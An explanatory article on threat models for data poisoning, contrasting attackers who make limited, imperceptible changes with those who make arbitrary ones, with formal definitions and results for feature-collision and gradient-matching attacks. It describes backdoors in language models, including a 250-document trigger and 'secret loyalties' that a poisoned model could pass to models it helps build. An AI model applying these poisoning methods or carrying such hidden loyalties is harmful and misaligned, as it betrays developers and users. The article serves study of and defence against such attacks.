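# Limited and Arbitrary Changes to Training Data: How Threat Models for Data Poisoning Grade the Attacker

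## Data poisoning and how a threat model describes the attacker

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may add new examples or alter existing ones. The developer, unaware of the change, then trains the model as usual. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. It distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model directly and does not need the training data.

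How much harm a poisoner can do depends heavily on what they can change. Some attackers can make only limited changes, each of which must be small or innocent-looking enough to pass inspection. Others can make arbitrary changes, putting anything in their examples, usually because nobody inspects that part of the data. "Limited" and "arbitrary" are descriptive names, and the literature also uses others. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses "bounded" and "unbounded", while *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) uses "bounded" and "arbitrary (unbounded)". The word "unbounded" is a little misleading because it applies only to the content of each example, and both papers still cap the number of examples that the attacker controls.

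### How a model learns, and the path its data takes

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and nobody sets these weights by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the training algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. In the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, the computer takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the model is on each one, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the error:

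θ ← θ − α · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, B for the batch and α for the step size. L is the loss, a number that grows with the error on one example, and ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. The sum runs over every example in the batch, so a planted example contributes a term just as a genuine one does. If a picture of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", the step makes the model slightly more likely to classify such pictures as speed limit signs.

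Clean examples often outweigh a few bad ones, but large networks have room to memorise unusual examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network can absorb poisoned examples with little loss of accuracy on normal ones, so the planted behaviour can go unnoticed.

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on data that they add in several stages. They first collect text, mostly from the web, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in this text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. Data on the scale of the web is hard to curate and control, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus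 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The next stage, post-training, uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data to shape how the model responds. Developers may give the model sample answers to imitate, ask people to compare its outputs and reward the kind they prefer, or reward it for correct answers in mathematics and programming. They then build the model into a product, release it, and monitor how it performs. After release, developers collect users' feedback and often train the model further to keep it up to date. Customers may also train it on their own data.

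An attacker could target any of these stages, but poisoning one gives no control over the next. For example, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that poison in the sample answers may lose its effect when the developer later trains the model on human preferences.

### What the attacker wants

Researchers usually sort poisoning attacks by three aims. The crudest is general degradation, where the attacker wants the model to work badly for everyone. In an early demonstration from 2008, researchers wrote spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail. A spam filter that learned from these messages flagged so much legitimate mail that it was hardly worth using. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers can usually detect this kind of attack from ordinary performance figures because the damage is so widespread.

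An attacker may instead want an error on one chosen input. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), uses the example of a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. The attacker picks one photograph of a stop sign and changes the training data so that the model classifies that photograph as a speed-limit sign. The model still classifies other signs correctly, so a test on a few thousand other photographs would not reveal the error.

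A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a trigger is present in its input. In the 2017 BadNets attack, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to link the patch with that class, so it assigned any image with the patch to that class and classified other images normally. Triggers can also be words. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to implant a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish after a set phrase. A backdoor requires more from the attacker than the other two aims do, because somebody has to put the trigger in the finished model's input.

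Data poisoning could do much more harm than causing misread signs or gibberish. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly advances some person's interests. In one version, a password sets off the disloyal behaviour, which makes it a backdoor. In another, the model pursues its hidden goal all the time without a trigger, and this version fits none of the three aims very well. According to the note, such attacks will become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build.

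### What the attacker knows and can do

Security researchers record such assumptions in a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They judge attacks and defences against this model. Cinà and colleagues organise theirs under goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is one of the aims above, plus details such as whether the attacker needs one specific wrong answer or would accept any.

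The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the training data, the model and the training method, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers often assume it because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less. In their two papers, Sosnin and his co-authors assume the attacker even knows the order in which the training examples arrive. Cinà and colleagues describe how an attacker without such knowledge can partly make up for it by training a stand-in model on similar data, designing the poison against that model, and hoping the poison also works on the real target.

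Capability covers which training data the attacker can change, how much of it, and how freely. The data might be web pages, a purchased data set, or people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. The poison budget is the amount the attacker can change, given as either a number of examples or a share of the whole. Limited and arbitrary changes differ in how freely the attacker can alter the data.

An attacker may control a training example without controlling its label. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with malware detectors. Anyone can submit a file to the services that collect suspicious software, but antivirus tools label it as malicious or benign. An attacker who can't choose the labels has to use a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example still has the label that a careful person would give it.

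### An image collection that staff look through, and a web crawl that nobody reads

A company that makes cameras for driver assistance might gather photographs of road signs from outside contributors and have its staff inspect and label every picture. If one contributor is an attacker, sending a stop sign marked "speed limit" would achieve nothing, since the staff assign the labels, and they would discard a square of random noise. The attacker can still make limited changes, sending a photograph of a stop sign that looks like a stop sign and gets the label "stop sign", but whose pixels differ from those of an honest photograph by less than a person would notice. Cinà and colleagues describe the same situation, in which experts or automatic procedures check the labels and the attacker turns to slight, imperceptible alterations that preserve what the picture shows.

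Whether a change is imperceptible depends on who or what inspects the data. Here people glance at photographs, and a statistical test on the same files might well flag changes they miss.

A second company might download billions of web pages to pretrain a language model. Anyone can publish a web page, as Anthropic notes, and what they publish may end up in the training data. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to check every example thoroughly at this scale. An attacker can therefore make arbitrary changes to the data. Their page can contain false claims, nonsense, or text unlike anything an honest person would write, and it doesn't have to resemble an original, because none exists.

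Both situations have counterparts outside the thought experiment. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay among its cases of data manipulation. Tay learned from conversations with the public in 2016 and soon picked up offensive language. Its users made arbitrary changes, since they could type whatever they liked to it. In another case on the list, much closer to limited changes, someone misled a model concerned with the blood thinner warfarin by making small, targeted edits to biomedical data.

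He and colleagues describe how Meta, the developer of the Llama models, cleaned its web data with safety filters, text extraction and automatic quality scoring before training. No person read the pages, but the software would have removed some of what an attacker might publish. The arbitrary level is therefore a worst case for a web crawl, in which the filters stop nothing the attacker cares about. Most real crawls probably give the attacker less freedom than that, and how much less depends on the filters.

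Even a small, carefully read data set is not safe from arbitrary changes. Forethought's note covers employees and hackers who insert data that the company has not tracked. If an insider can add files after the reviewers have finished, careful reading won't catch them. Just to know that the files were there, the company would need a tamper-proof record of everything that went into training.

### Whether an attack could happen to a particular developer

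The attacker's capability level determines whether a demonstrated attack could happen to a given developer. Suppose an experiment shows that a few hundred mislabelled images ruin a sign classifier. This attack poses little risk to the camera company, whose staff label every picture themselves, but a considerable risk to a competitor that takes its labels from the internet.

He et al. think that research on language models has been careless about the attacker's access to training data. Most of the threat models they reviewed simply assume that the attacker can insert or modify this data. They argue that this assumption often lacks support because developers keep much of the data private, clean it thoroughly, and supervise the people who write and rate post-training examples.

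The criticism is strongest for post-training data that a company produces in-house. It is weaker for web data, because He and colleagues themselves cite work showing that attackers could time Wikipedia edits to appear in the copies that developers download. Outsiders can sometimes contribute to post-training data too. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately draw this data from large numbers of people.

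Results for attacks also carry over in only one direction, from limited changes to arbitrary ones. An attack that works with limited changes threatens both the company with the inspected photographs and the company with the unread crawl, because an attacker who may insert anything can insert something subtle. An attack that depends on blatant content threatens only the company with the unread crawl. Results for defences carry over in the opposite direction. Protection that holds against arbitrary changes also holds against limited ones, but a proof of safety against small alterations gives no assurance once the attacker can write whole documents. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which presents a method for producing such proofs, states that a guarantee is valid only within the constraints of the attacker it assumes.

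All of this assumes that the attackers have equal poison budgets. If one attacker can make invisible changes to half the pictures in a collection and another can write ten documents from scratch, neither can do everything the other can.

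## How limited and arbitrary changes are defined

An attacker who controls 1% of a training set might only be able to relabel those examples, or might be able to replace them with anything. Researchers therefore specify separately which operations the attacker can perform, how much of the data they can poison (the poison budget), and how far they can change each example and its label. The attacker's knowledge affects how well they can use these capabilities.

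### Operations and budget

An attacker might add examples, modify them, delete them, change their labels, or change the order in which the model sees them. Few threat models allow all five operations. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks on the sample answers that language models learn to imitate. Its attacker can only add a small number of prompts with answers, and has no control over the order of the data, the training algorithm or the starting model's weights. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), every example has one of two labels, and the attacker can only switch some of these labels.

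*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who can change labels, features, or both. Features are the numbers that describe an example to the model, such as the brightness of each pixel. The models in that paper predict quantities, so their labels are numbers rather than categories. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also treat a record of which of two answers a person preferred as a kind of label.

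Researchers state the poison budget as a count or as a share of the training data, and a small share can be a large count. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the backdoor attack with 250 planted documents and another attack that reaches 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. Neither measure suits every attack. The effect of the 250 documents depended on their number, whatever the size of the data set. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect of their own attack depended on the share, since 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

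Researchers decide what counts as a small budget partly by habit. According to *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), they had by then used 1% as a standard share for over ten years. Cinà and colleagues classify anything up to 10% as "small". Ten percent of LAION-400M would be 40 million images, which few attackers could hope to control. Large shares are more plausible when the data comes from sensors. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks* points out that a handful of suppliers often make all the devices in use, so an attacker who can break into one device can break into many others with little extra effort.

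Some attackers don't know their budget, meaning how many training examples they control. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers someone who posts text on the web but cannot control which pages end up in the training set. If they posted 1,000 pages and each had a 5% chance of inclusion, they could expect to control about 50 examples, but the actual number would vary by chance.

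### Measuring the size of a change

To limit how far an attacker may alter an example, researchers measure the change with a norm, which reduces it to a single number. For a picture stored as color values from 0 to 255, the ∞-norm is the largest change to any one value, so a perturbation bound of ε = 8 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8. The 0-norm counts how many values changed, however large each change is. A threat model needs to specify which norm it uses, because the same change can be small in one and large in another. A white dot on a dark picture, for example, is small in the 0-norm and large in the ∞-norm, while a faint tint over the whole picture is the reverse.

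Changes to labels have a separate bound, ν (the Greek letter nu). For categorical labels, the 0-norm of a change is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. For numerical labels, ν is the most the attacker can change each label. In a dataset of house prices, for example, ν might be $5,000.

### The formal sets

A formal threat model describes the attacker by the set of all training sets they could produce. Let D be the clean training set, with N examples, where xᵢ stands for the features of example number i and yᵢ for its label. A tilde marks the version after the attack, so D̃ is the poisoned set and x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the features and label that the model actually trains on. In their 2026 paper, Sosnin and colleagues define a bounded attacker, who makes limited changes, by these conditions:

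‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε and ‖yᵢ − ỹᵢ‖_q ≤ ν for every i in I, where |I| ≤ n

I is the list of examples that the attacker changes, |I| is its length, and n is the poison budget. Examples outside I stay the same. The double bars stand for a norm, with p marking the norm for features and q the norm for labels. The paper uses the ∞-norm for features. For labels, it uses the 0-norm when they are categories and the ∞-norm when they are numbers.

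With N = 50,000, n = 500, ε = 8 and ν = 0, the attacker could pick any 500 pictures and shift their color values by up to 8 steps each, but could not change any labels. Setting ν to 0 gives the paper's version of a clean-label attack, while setting ε to 0 instead gives label flipping, in which only the labels change.

The 2024 paper by Sosnin and colleagues combines the same five quantities in one expression, ⟨n, ε, p, ν, q⟩, and attaches it to 𝒯 to denote the set of all data sets that such an attacker could produce.

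For arbitrary changes, the 2026 paper drops both bounds:

D̃ = (D ∖ S) ∪ S̃, where |S| = |S̃| ≤ n

Here S is the group of examples the attacker removes, and S̃ is the group the attacker adds. The sign ∖ means "without" and ∪ means "together with". The new examples don't need to have anything in common with the old ones. They must lie within some fixed range for the mathematics to work, but that range can cover every possible input, such as every picture with color values from 0 to 255.

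The 2024 paper defines its unbounded attacker as one who can add and/or remove up to n examples, so the data set can grow or shrink. In the 2026 version, the data set always has N examples, and each replacement takes the original example's place in the training order. Ghitu and Wicker use a third definition, |D △ D̃| ≤ r, where D △ D̃ is the set of examples that are in only one of the two data sets. Read literally, this counts a replacement as two changes, a removal and an addition. A limit of 100 would then allow 100 additions but only 50 replacements, so the same limit can give attackers different amounts of power in different papers.

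### When one level contains the other

Suppose two attackers can both change up to n existing examples, one within bounds and the other without. The second attacker can reproduce anything the first can do, by taking out each original and putting in its slightly altered version. The limited set therefore lies inside the arbitrary set. (Both sets have to exclude impossible values. A color value of 250 plus 8 steps would be 258, which no picture file can hold.)

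Let M(D̃) be the model that results from training on D̃, and let J measure how well the attack succeeds on that model. Then

max J(M(D̃)) over the limited set ≤ max J(M(D̃)) over the arbitrary set

because a search through more options can't have a worse best result. This is why protection against arbitrary changes also covers limited ones: a defense that keeps the right-hand side below some level of harm does the same for the left. An attack found within the limited set belongs to the arbitrary set too, which makes it the stronger demonstration.

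The argument about defenses holds only if the defense works against every change in the larger set. A filter may catch all the obvious junk in a test and still miss pictures with slightly altered pixels. Its developer has then shown only that it withstands some arbitrary changes, which is a much weaker result than showing that it withstands all of them.

For the arbitrary attacker to be able to produce every data set the limited one can, the two must also have the same operations available. The attacker in *PoisonForge* can add examples with any content but can't change or remove the originals. They therefore can't produce a data set in which an original example has been slightly altered, as a limited attacker who edits examples could.

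Limited attackers can be ranked against each other in the same way. Raising n, ε or ν while the other two stay fixed gives a larger set. But an attacker who can only flip labels and one who can only shift pixels share only the option of leaving the data alone, so neither ranks above the other. The ranking is therefore a partial order, meaning that some pairs have no order.

The attacker's knowledge affects which member of these sets the attacker finds, but it isn't part of how the sets are defined. Someone who knows everything about the training run could in principle find the most harmful member, so the maximum in the inequality describes a fully informed attacker. The 2026 paper allows for attackers who watch the weights change during training and revise their aims as they go. The label-flipping attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers* knows what kind of model the victim will train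 but not the loss function or the training procedure, so may well make a less harmful choice.

Attackers can also know about the defense. Forethought suggests testing defenses by giving a team of attackers more and more power until they succeed. The team could be allowed to add large amounts of poisoned data at any point in training, try repeatedly to get past the defender's checks, or inspect the half-trained model. Adding more poisoned data enlarges the set of possible data sets, while the other two powers mainly help the team search that set.

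### Fifty replaced images against 50,000 altered ones

The ranking also fails when budgets differ. In a collection of 50,000 color images, one attacker might be able to replace up to 50 with any images and labels, while another can shift every color value in all 50,000 by up to 8 steps but can't change the labels. Only the first could insert a black square labeled "ship", but the second could alter more than 50 images.

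The second attacker's changes can add up to about 1.2 billion steps, roughly 31 times the maximum of 39 million for the 50 replacements. But this total is a poor guide to the damage, which probably depends more on how much clean data remains. The first attack leaves the model 49,950 clean images to learn from, while the second may leave none.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that a data set of altered images with their original labels was useless for training a classifier of ordinary photographs. An attacker who can only add examples cannot achieve this, because even if they doubled the size of the collection, half of it would still be clean. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider the seemingly minor difference between altering and adding examples important for both the design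 of attacks and their results.

The 50 replacements may be the greater danger if the attacker wants a backdoor or an error on one chosen picture, but they would be a poor way to ruin the classifier for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues observe that simple label flipping may need a large percentage of the data to do that. Which of the two attackers is more dangerous therefore depends on their goals as well as their capability levels.

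### Small, imperceptible and unreviewed

Many papers limit the norm of a change to keep it hidden. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, caps the ∞-norm "to preserve imperceptibility". A low cap is a reasonable shortcut for hiding changes from people looking at pictures, but a norm measures the difference between two files and doesn't account for who will look at them.

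Nobody will notice if a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, but the change can be enormous in the ∞-norm, because pixel values may jump by nearly the full 255 steps wherever a dark edge meets a bright one. A faint pattern repeated across thousands of pictures can stay within a tight bound and escape every human viewer, while a statistical test on the whole collection finds it easily. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) discusses attacks that overlay a faint copy of one picture on another, which people spot more easily as the overlay becomes more opaque. Qiu thinks that keeping such an overlay hidden takes careful inspection by eye, and that simple distance measurements are not enough.

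A change can even be visible. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A photograph of a person wearing sunglasses looks like ordinary data.

Label flipping shows most clearly that inspectors can notice changes a norm doesn't measure, because it leaves the image unchanged (ε = 0). In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), experts from three professional labeling companies searched poisoned data sets. They removed 91.67% of the poisoned examples in an attack that changed only labels, and did far worse on attacks that changed only features. The study tested just one label-only attack, so the exact figure may not apply to others.

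A norm bound makes little sense for text because words are discrete, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and can't be changed by a small percentage. Counting altered characters doesn't help much either. Replacing "do" with "don't" adds only three characters but reverses an instruction, while a thorough rewording may change nearly every character and keep the meaning. A "limited" change to text therefore has to be one that a specified inspector would let through. Draganov and colleagues used no ε-style bound, and their poison still worked after a language model informed of how the attack operated had screened the data.

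Whether anyone reviews the data depends on the developer. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset* considers a developer who has a small labeled collection and scrapes a much larger unlabeled one from the internet. The scraped pictures need no human labels, so quite possibly no one looks at them. A poisoned picture in that collection might be obviously odd and still get through. If the developer started checking, that picture would be caught, but a truly imperceptible change would still get through.

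### Clean labels and clean samples

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) defines a clean-label attack by how the data looks to an expert observer. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack by someone who doesn't control the labels. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) define it as the case ν = 0, where the label doesn't change.

These definitions usually agree, but they can differ when the bound on features is loose. With ν = 0 and a very large ε, an attacker could turn a picture of a stop sign into one of a speed-limit sign without changing the label "stop sign", which would then be wrong. A small ε prevents this, as does a reviewer who checks whether pictures match their labels.

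In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the examples' features, though the name can also suggest that the examples are clean. *SAGE* (2026) explains that these attacks survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label, because every poisoned example is still consistent with its label. But a reviewer who compared the files with the originals would find the changes at once.

Deleting and reordering examples are different because every remaining file still matches its original and has the right label, so checking examples individually won't reveal the change. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) rule out reordering by holding the order fixed. This is a sensible simplification for many threat models, since changing the order generally requires access to the training run, which someone who only contributes data doesn't have.

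Surveys use the term "clean-label" inconsistently. Cinà and colleagues list the *Poison Frogs* attack as clean-label, while Qiu puts it in a separate category called "watermarking", even though the full title of *Poison Frogs* includes "clean-label".

### Adding data and modifying data

An attacker who makes limited changes often needs more access than one who makes arbitrary changes. Lu and colleagues point out that without breaking into the developer's database, an attacker can normally only add data, for instance by putting it on the web and waiting for the developer to collect it. Changing examples that the developer already has usually requires compromising the database, which they consider less realistic. An attacker who wants to shift a few pixels in a company's stored pictures has to get into the company's systems first, even though this is a much smaller change than posting nonsense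 on a website.

This rule has exceptions, because people can alter data before the developer collects it. For example, a contributor to the camera company's collection of road signs can edit their own photographs before sending them in. In the notation above, they have modified examples that would otherwise have arrived clean, without needing to break in.

The owner of a whole collection can alter every picture before publishing it, so that nobody can train a useful model on the collection. Researchers call such pictures "unlearnable examples". The "attacker" here is protecting their own data, so it is natural to assume full access to all of it. Lu and colleagues mention criticism that the technique gives owners a false sense of security.

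An attacker can even make arbitrary changes to an existing data set without access to the developer's systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe data sets that consist of a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content of an existing entry with anything.

### How two standard taxonomies list capabilities

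Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training examples
- model control, meaning control of the weights
- testing data control, the power to alter inputs to the finished model
- source code control, which covers the learning algorithm and the software libraries it uses
- query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs
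- label limit, which is really a restriction, because it means that the attacker does not control the labels

The list for generative AI, such as chatbots, has four entries. It keeps training data control, model control and query access, and adds resource control, which is the power to change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use.

Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's capability into influence on the learning setting and changes to the data. The attacker may supply data to a developer who trains a model from scratch or adapts an existing one, or may carry out the whole training for a customer. To describe changes to the data, Cinà and colleagues write p for the share of the data that the attacker manipulates, δ for the change to an example, and Δ for the set of changes that the attacker may choose from. If changes are limited, Δ contains only changes within ε. If they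 are arbitrary, Δ contains every possible change.

| | Vassilev and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues | Sosnin and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison budget | "a subset" of the data | share p | count n |
| Size of each change | not specified | set Δ | bound ε, or no bound |
| Labels | label limit | label-flip or clean-label | bound ν, or no bound |
| Order of the data | not listed | not listed | fixed |
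| Access beyond the training data | weights, source code, queries, test inputs | the whole training process, test inputs | none during training |

The NIST list covers more kinds of access to a system, but it includes no measure of how much data the attacker controls or how far they can change it. An attacker with 50 replacements and one with 50,000 slightly altered images both have "training data control", and the list distinguishes them only by the second attacker's lack of control over labels. The scheme of Cinà and colleagues separates them by p and Δ. The omission is a little surprising because NIST credits their survey as the inspiration for its classification of poisoning attacks, and Alina Oprea is an author of both documents.

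*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a newer survey, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, whether the attacker manipulates labels, what the attacker knows, and how the victim trains the model. These four dimensions, like the NIST list, don't include the poison budget or the size of a change, so anyone using either to distinguish limited from arbitrary attackers has to add both measures.

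## Attacks limited to changes a reviewer would miss

A reviewer looks at a training picture and sees a frog, but the training algorithm uses every pixel value to compute how to change the model's weights. Even a color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values. An attacker can shift each one by too little to notice and choose the shifts so that their effects on the model add up. The picture still shows a frog and has the label "frog", but training on it moves the weights in a direction that suits the attacker.

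### Feature collision

An image classifier has two parts. Most of its layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses that list to pick a class. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, researchers exploited this division with an attack called feature collision. They took a target picture t, which they wanted the model to misread, and a base picture b from the class they wanted the model to assign to it. They then searched for a poison picture p that made this sum as small as possible:

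‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f turns a picture into its features. The first term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the target, and the second is small when the poison looks like the base. β sets the balance between them. If the base is a dog and the target is a fish, a reviewer sees a dog and labels the poison "dog", but the last layer receives almost the same numbers as it would for the fish. Once the layer is trained to classify the poison as a dog, it will probably classify the fish as a dog too.

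The researchers tested this on a classifier of dogs and fish, using 1,800 ordinary photographs and one poisoned photograph. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times with different targets, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The attack also succeeded every time when they capped the change to any pixel value at 2 steps out of 255.

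The conditions strongly favored the attacker, though. The researchers retrained only the last layer, which had more weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. When they retrained all the layers, a single poison image failed. The early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target, and the poison's features moved back among those of the class it looked like.

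To get the attack working again, the researchers used about 50 poisons made from different base pictures and overlaid the target on each at 30% opacity. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the aim was to get a bird classified as a dog. But an overlay this strong can shift a pixel value by as much as 76 steps, so the change is limited only in a loose sense. The researchers report that people often find such overlays hard to recognize in tiny pictures, and that the overlays become noticeable at 50% opacity.

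### Gradient matching

Feature collision works only if the early layers stay roughly as the attacker found them. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, point out that it therefore fails when the developer trains a model from scratch, starting with random weights. To poison that kind of training, the attacker has to anticipate the model that will come out of it. This is a problem with two levels:

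choose δ to minimize L(x_t, y_adv; θ*(δ)),

where θ*(δ) minimizes (1/N) · Σ L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The second line is ordinary training. The developer looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on N pictures, unaware that the attacker has added a small change δᵢ to some of them. In the first line, the attacker chooses those changes so that the trained model gives the target picture x_t the wrong label y_adv. Every δᵢ must stay within the pixel bound ε, and most of them are zero.

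Solving this exactly is infeasible for a large network, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to see what each small adjustment does. Huang and colleagues approximated the answer by looking only two training steps ahead, on 24 partly trained models. Their method worked on models trained from scratch, but Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that using it to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

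An attacker without limits would add the target photograph to the training data with the wrong label, and its gradient would move the weights toward the wrong answer. But each update depends only on the batch's average gradient. If the gradients of a group of normal-looking photographs add up to about the same direction, the model takes about the same step without the mislabeled photograph. Geiping and colleagues adjusted their poisons until the poisons' combined gradient matched the direction of the mislabeled photograph's gradient as closely as the pixel bound allowed.

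They did this using a single trained model, but the poison has to affect a new model whose weights start out random and change during training. They proved that ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss if the directions stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The proof assumes the alignment, so they measured it. On average, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but was negative on clean data.

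In their main tests, Geiping and colleagues set ε to 16 and altered 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, which came to 500 pictures out of 50,000. A newly trained ResNet-18, a common type of network, gave the target the attacker's chosen label in 90% of trials. Under the same conditions, the rate was 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. On ImageNet, the attack reached 80% with ε set to 8 and only 0.05% of the photographs altered. It was less successful against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the attacker can't inspect. Even with ε set to 32, the attacker's label came first in only one of five runs, although it was among the top five every time.

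### Whether people notice

A change of 16 is about 6% of the scale from 0 to 255. A medium gray of value 128 could become as light as 144 or as dark as 112. Most people could tell those two grays apart as solid blocks, but poisoning usually raises some pixel values and lowers neighboring ones. The result tends to look like faint grain or blotches, which are easier to see against a clear sky than in fur or leaves.

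Geiping and colleagues call their poisons nearly imperceptible, but other researchers have treated much smaller changes as obvious. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people tried to pick out altered pictures. The researchers altered the pictures in a way that fools already trained models, but limited the changes with the same sort of bound as the poisons. To show participants what to look for, they used a picture with a bound of 8 as their "highly perturbed" example, and one with a bound of 1 to show how hard the task could be.

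In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), three people looked at each of 120 pairs of pictures and flagged only 0.83% of the poisoned ones, which were altered within a bound of 8. The researchers describe this evidence as limited because the study was small. The participants also had to choose the better picture in each pair, so the result may reflect routine labeling more than a deliberate search for tampering.

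*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a harder test. Twenty people were told what backdoor triggers typically look like and then asked to pick the one poisoned picture from each group of five. They did no better than random guessing, on both small and high-resolution pictures. So some poisons escape people who are looking for them. But this attack was different from gradient matching, and the result doesn't establish that every change of up to 16 would go unnoticed.

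Whether a reviewer notices a change also depends on what they can compare the picture with. *Hide and Seek* (2022) reports separate studies for different kinds of inspector. In one, participants saw pairs of pictures and judged whether the two were identical. In another, participants saw three clean pictures from a data set and then judged 20 others from the same set. The paper describes the owners of the original data as the strongest defenders. A developer who collects photographs from strangers has no originals and is in a much weaker position.

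### How the attacks fare under other conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, suspected that published success rates depended heavily on how each paper had set up its tests. They reran four attacks under conditions close to the original ones and then changed the conditions. Before the changes, feature collision had a success rate of 92%, and convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, had a success rate of 88%.

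These figures fell to 51% and 19% when the victim trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and randomly flipped and cropped the pictures, both of which are standard practice. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim used a different type of network from the one the attacker had designed the poison for. Feature collision was also highly specific to its target photograph, and worked only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored that photograph from left to right. This is a serious weakness in an attack meant to make a camera misread a real stop sign, because the sign looks slightly different each time the camera sees it.

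Some of the "clean" pictures were also visibly altered. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that feature collision distorted beyond recognition and an airplane that convex polytope covered in noise. All four attacks became less effective when the researchers imposed a bound of 8.

This criticism came from within the field. Tom Goldstein is an author of *Poison Frogs*, *MetaPoison*, *Witches' Brew* and the critique itself.

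Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a standard benchmark. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, it allows 500 poisons with a bound of 8 and averages the results over three types of network, only one of which the attacker knows. Five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth, gradient matching, succeeded 26% of the time. Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark and got about 30%, which they raised to 41% by designing the poison on six models that covered all three types of network. Most of the gain came from VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35%.

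| Attack and source | Poisoned pictures | Pixel bound | How the victim trains | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, *Poison Frogs* | 1 | 2 | last layer only | 100% |
| Feature collision with overlay, *Poison Frogs* | 50 | none | all layers, from trained weights | about 60% |
| Gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues | 500 | 16 | from scratch, known network type | 90% |
| Feature collision, Schwarzschild and colleagues | 500 | 8 | from scratch, three network types | 1.3% |
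| Gradient matching, Schwarzschild and colleagues | 500 | 8 | from scratch, three network types | 26% |

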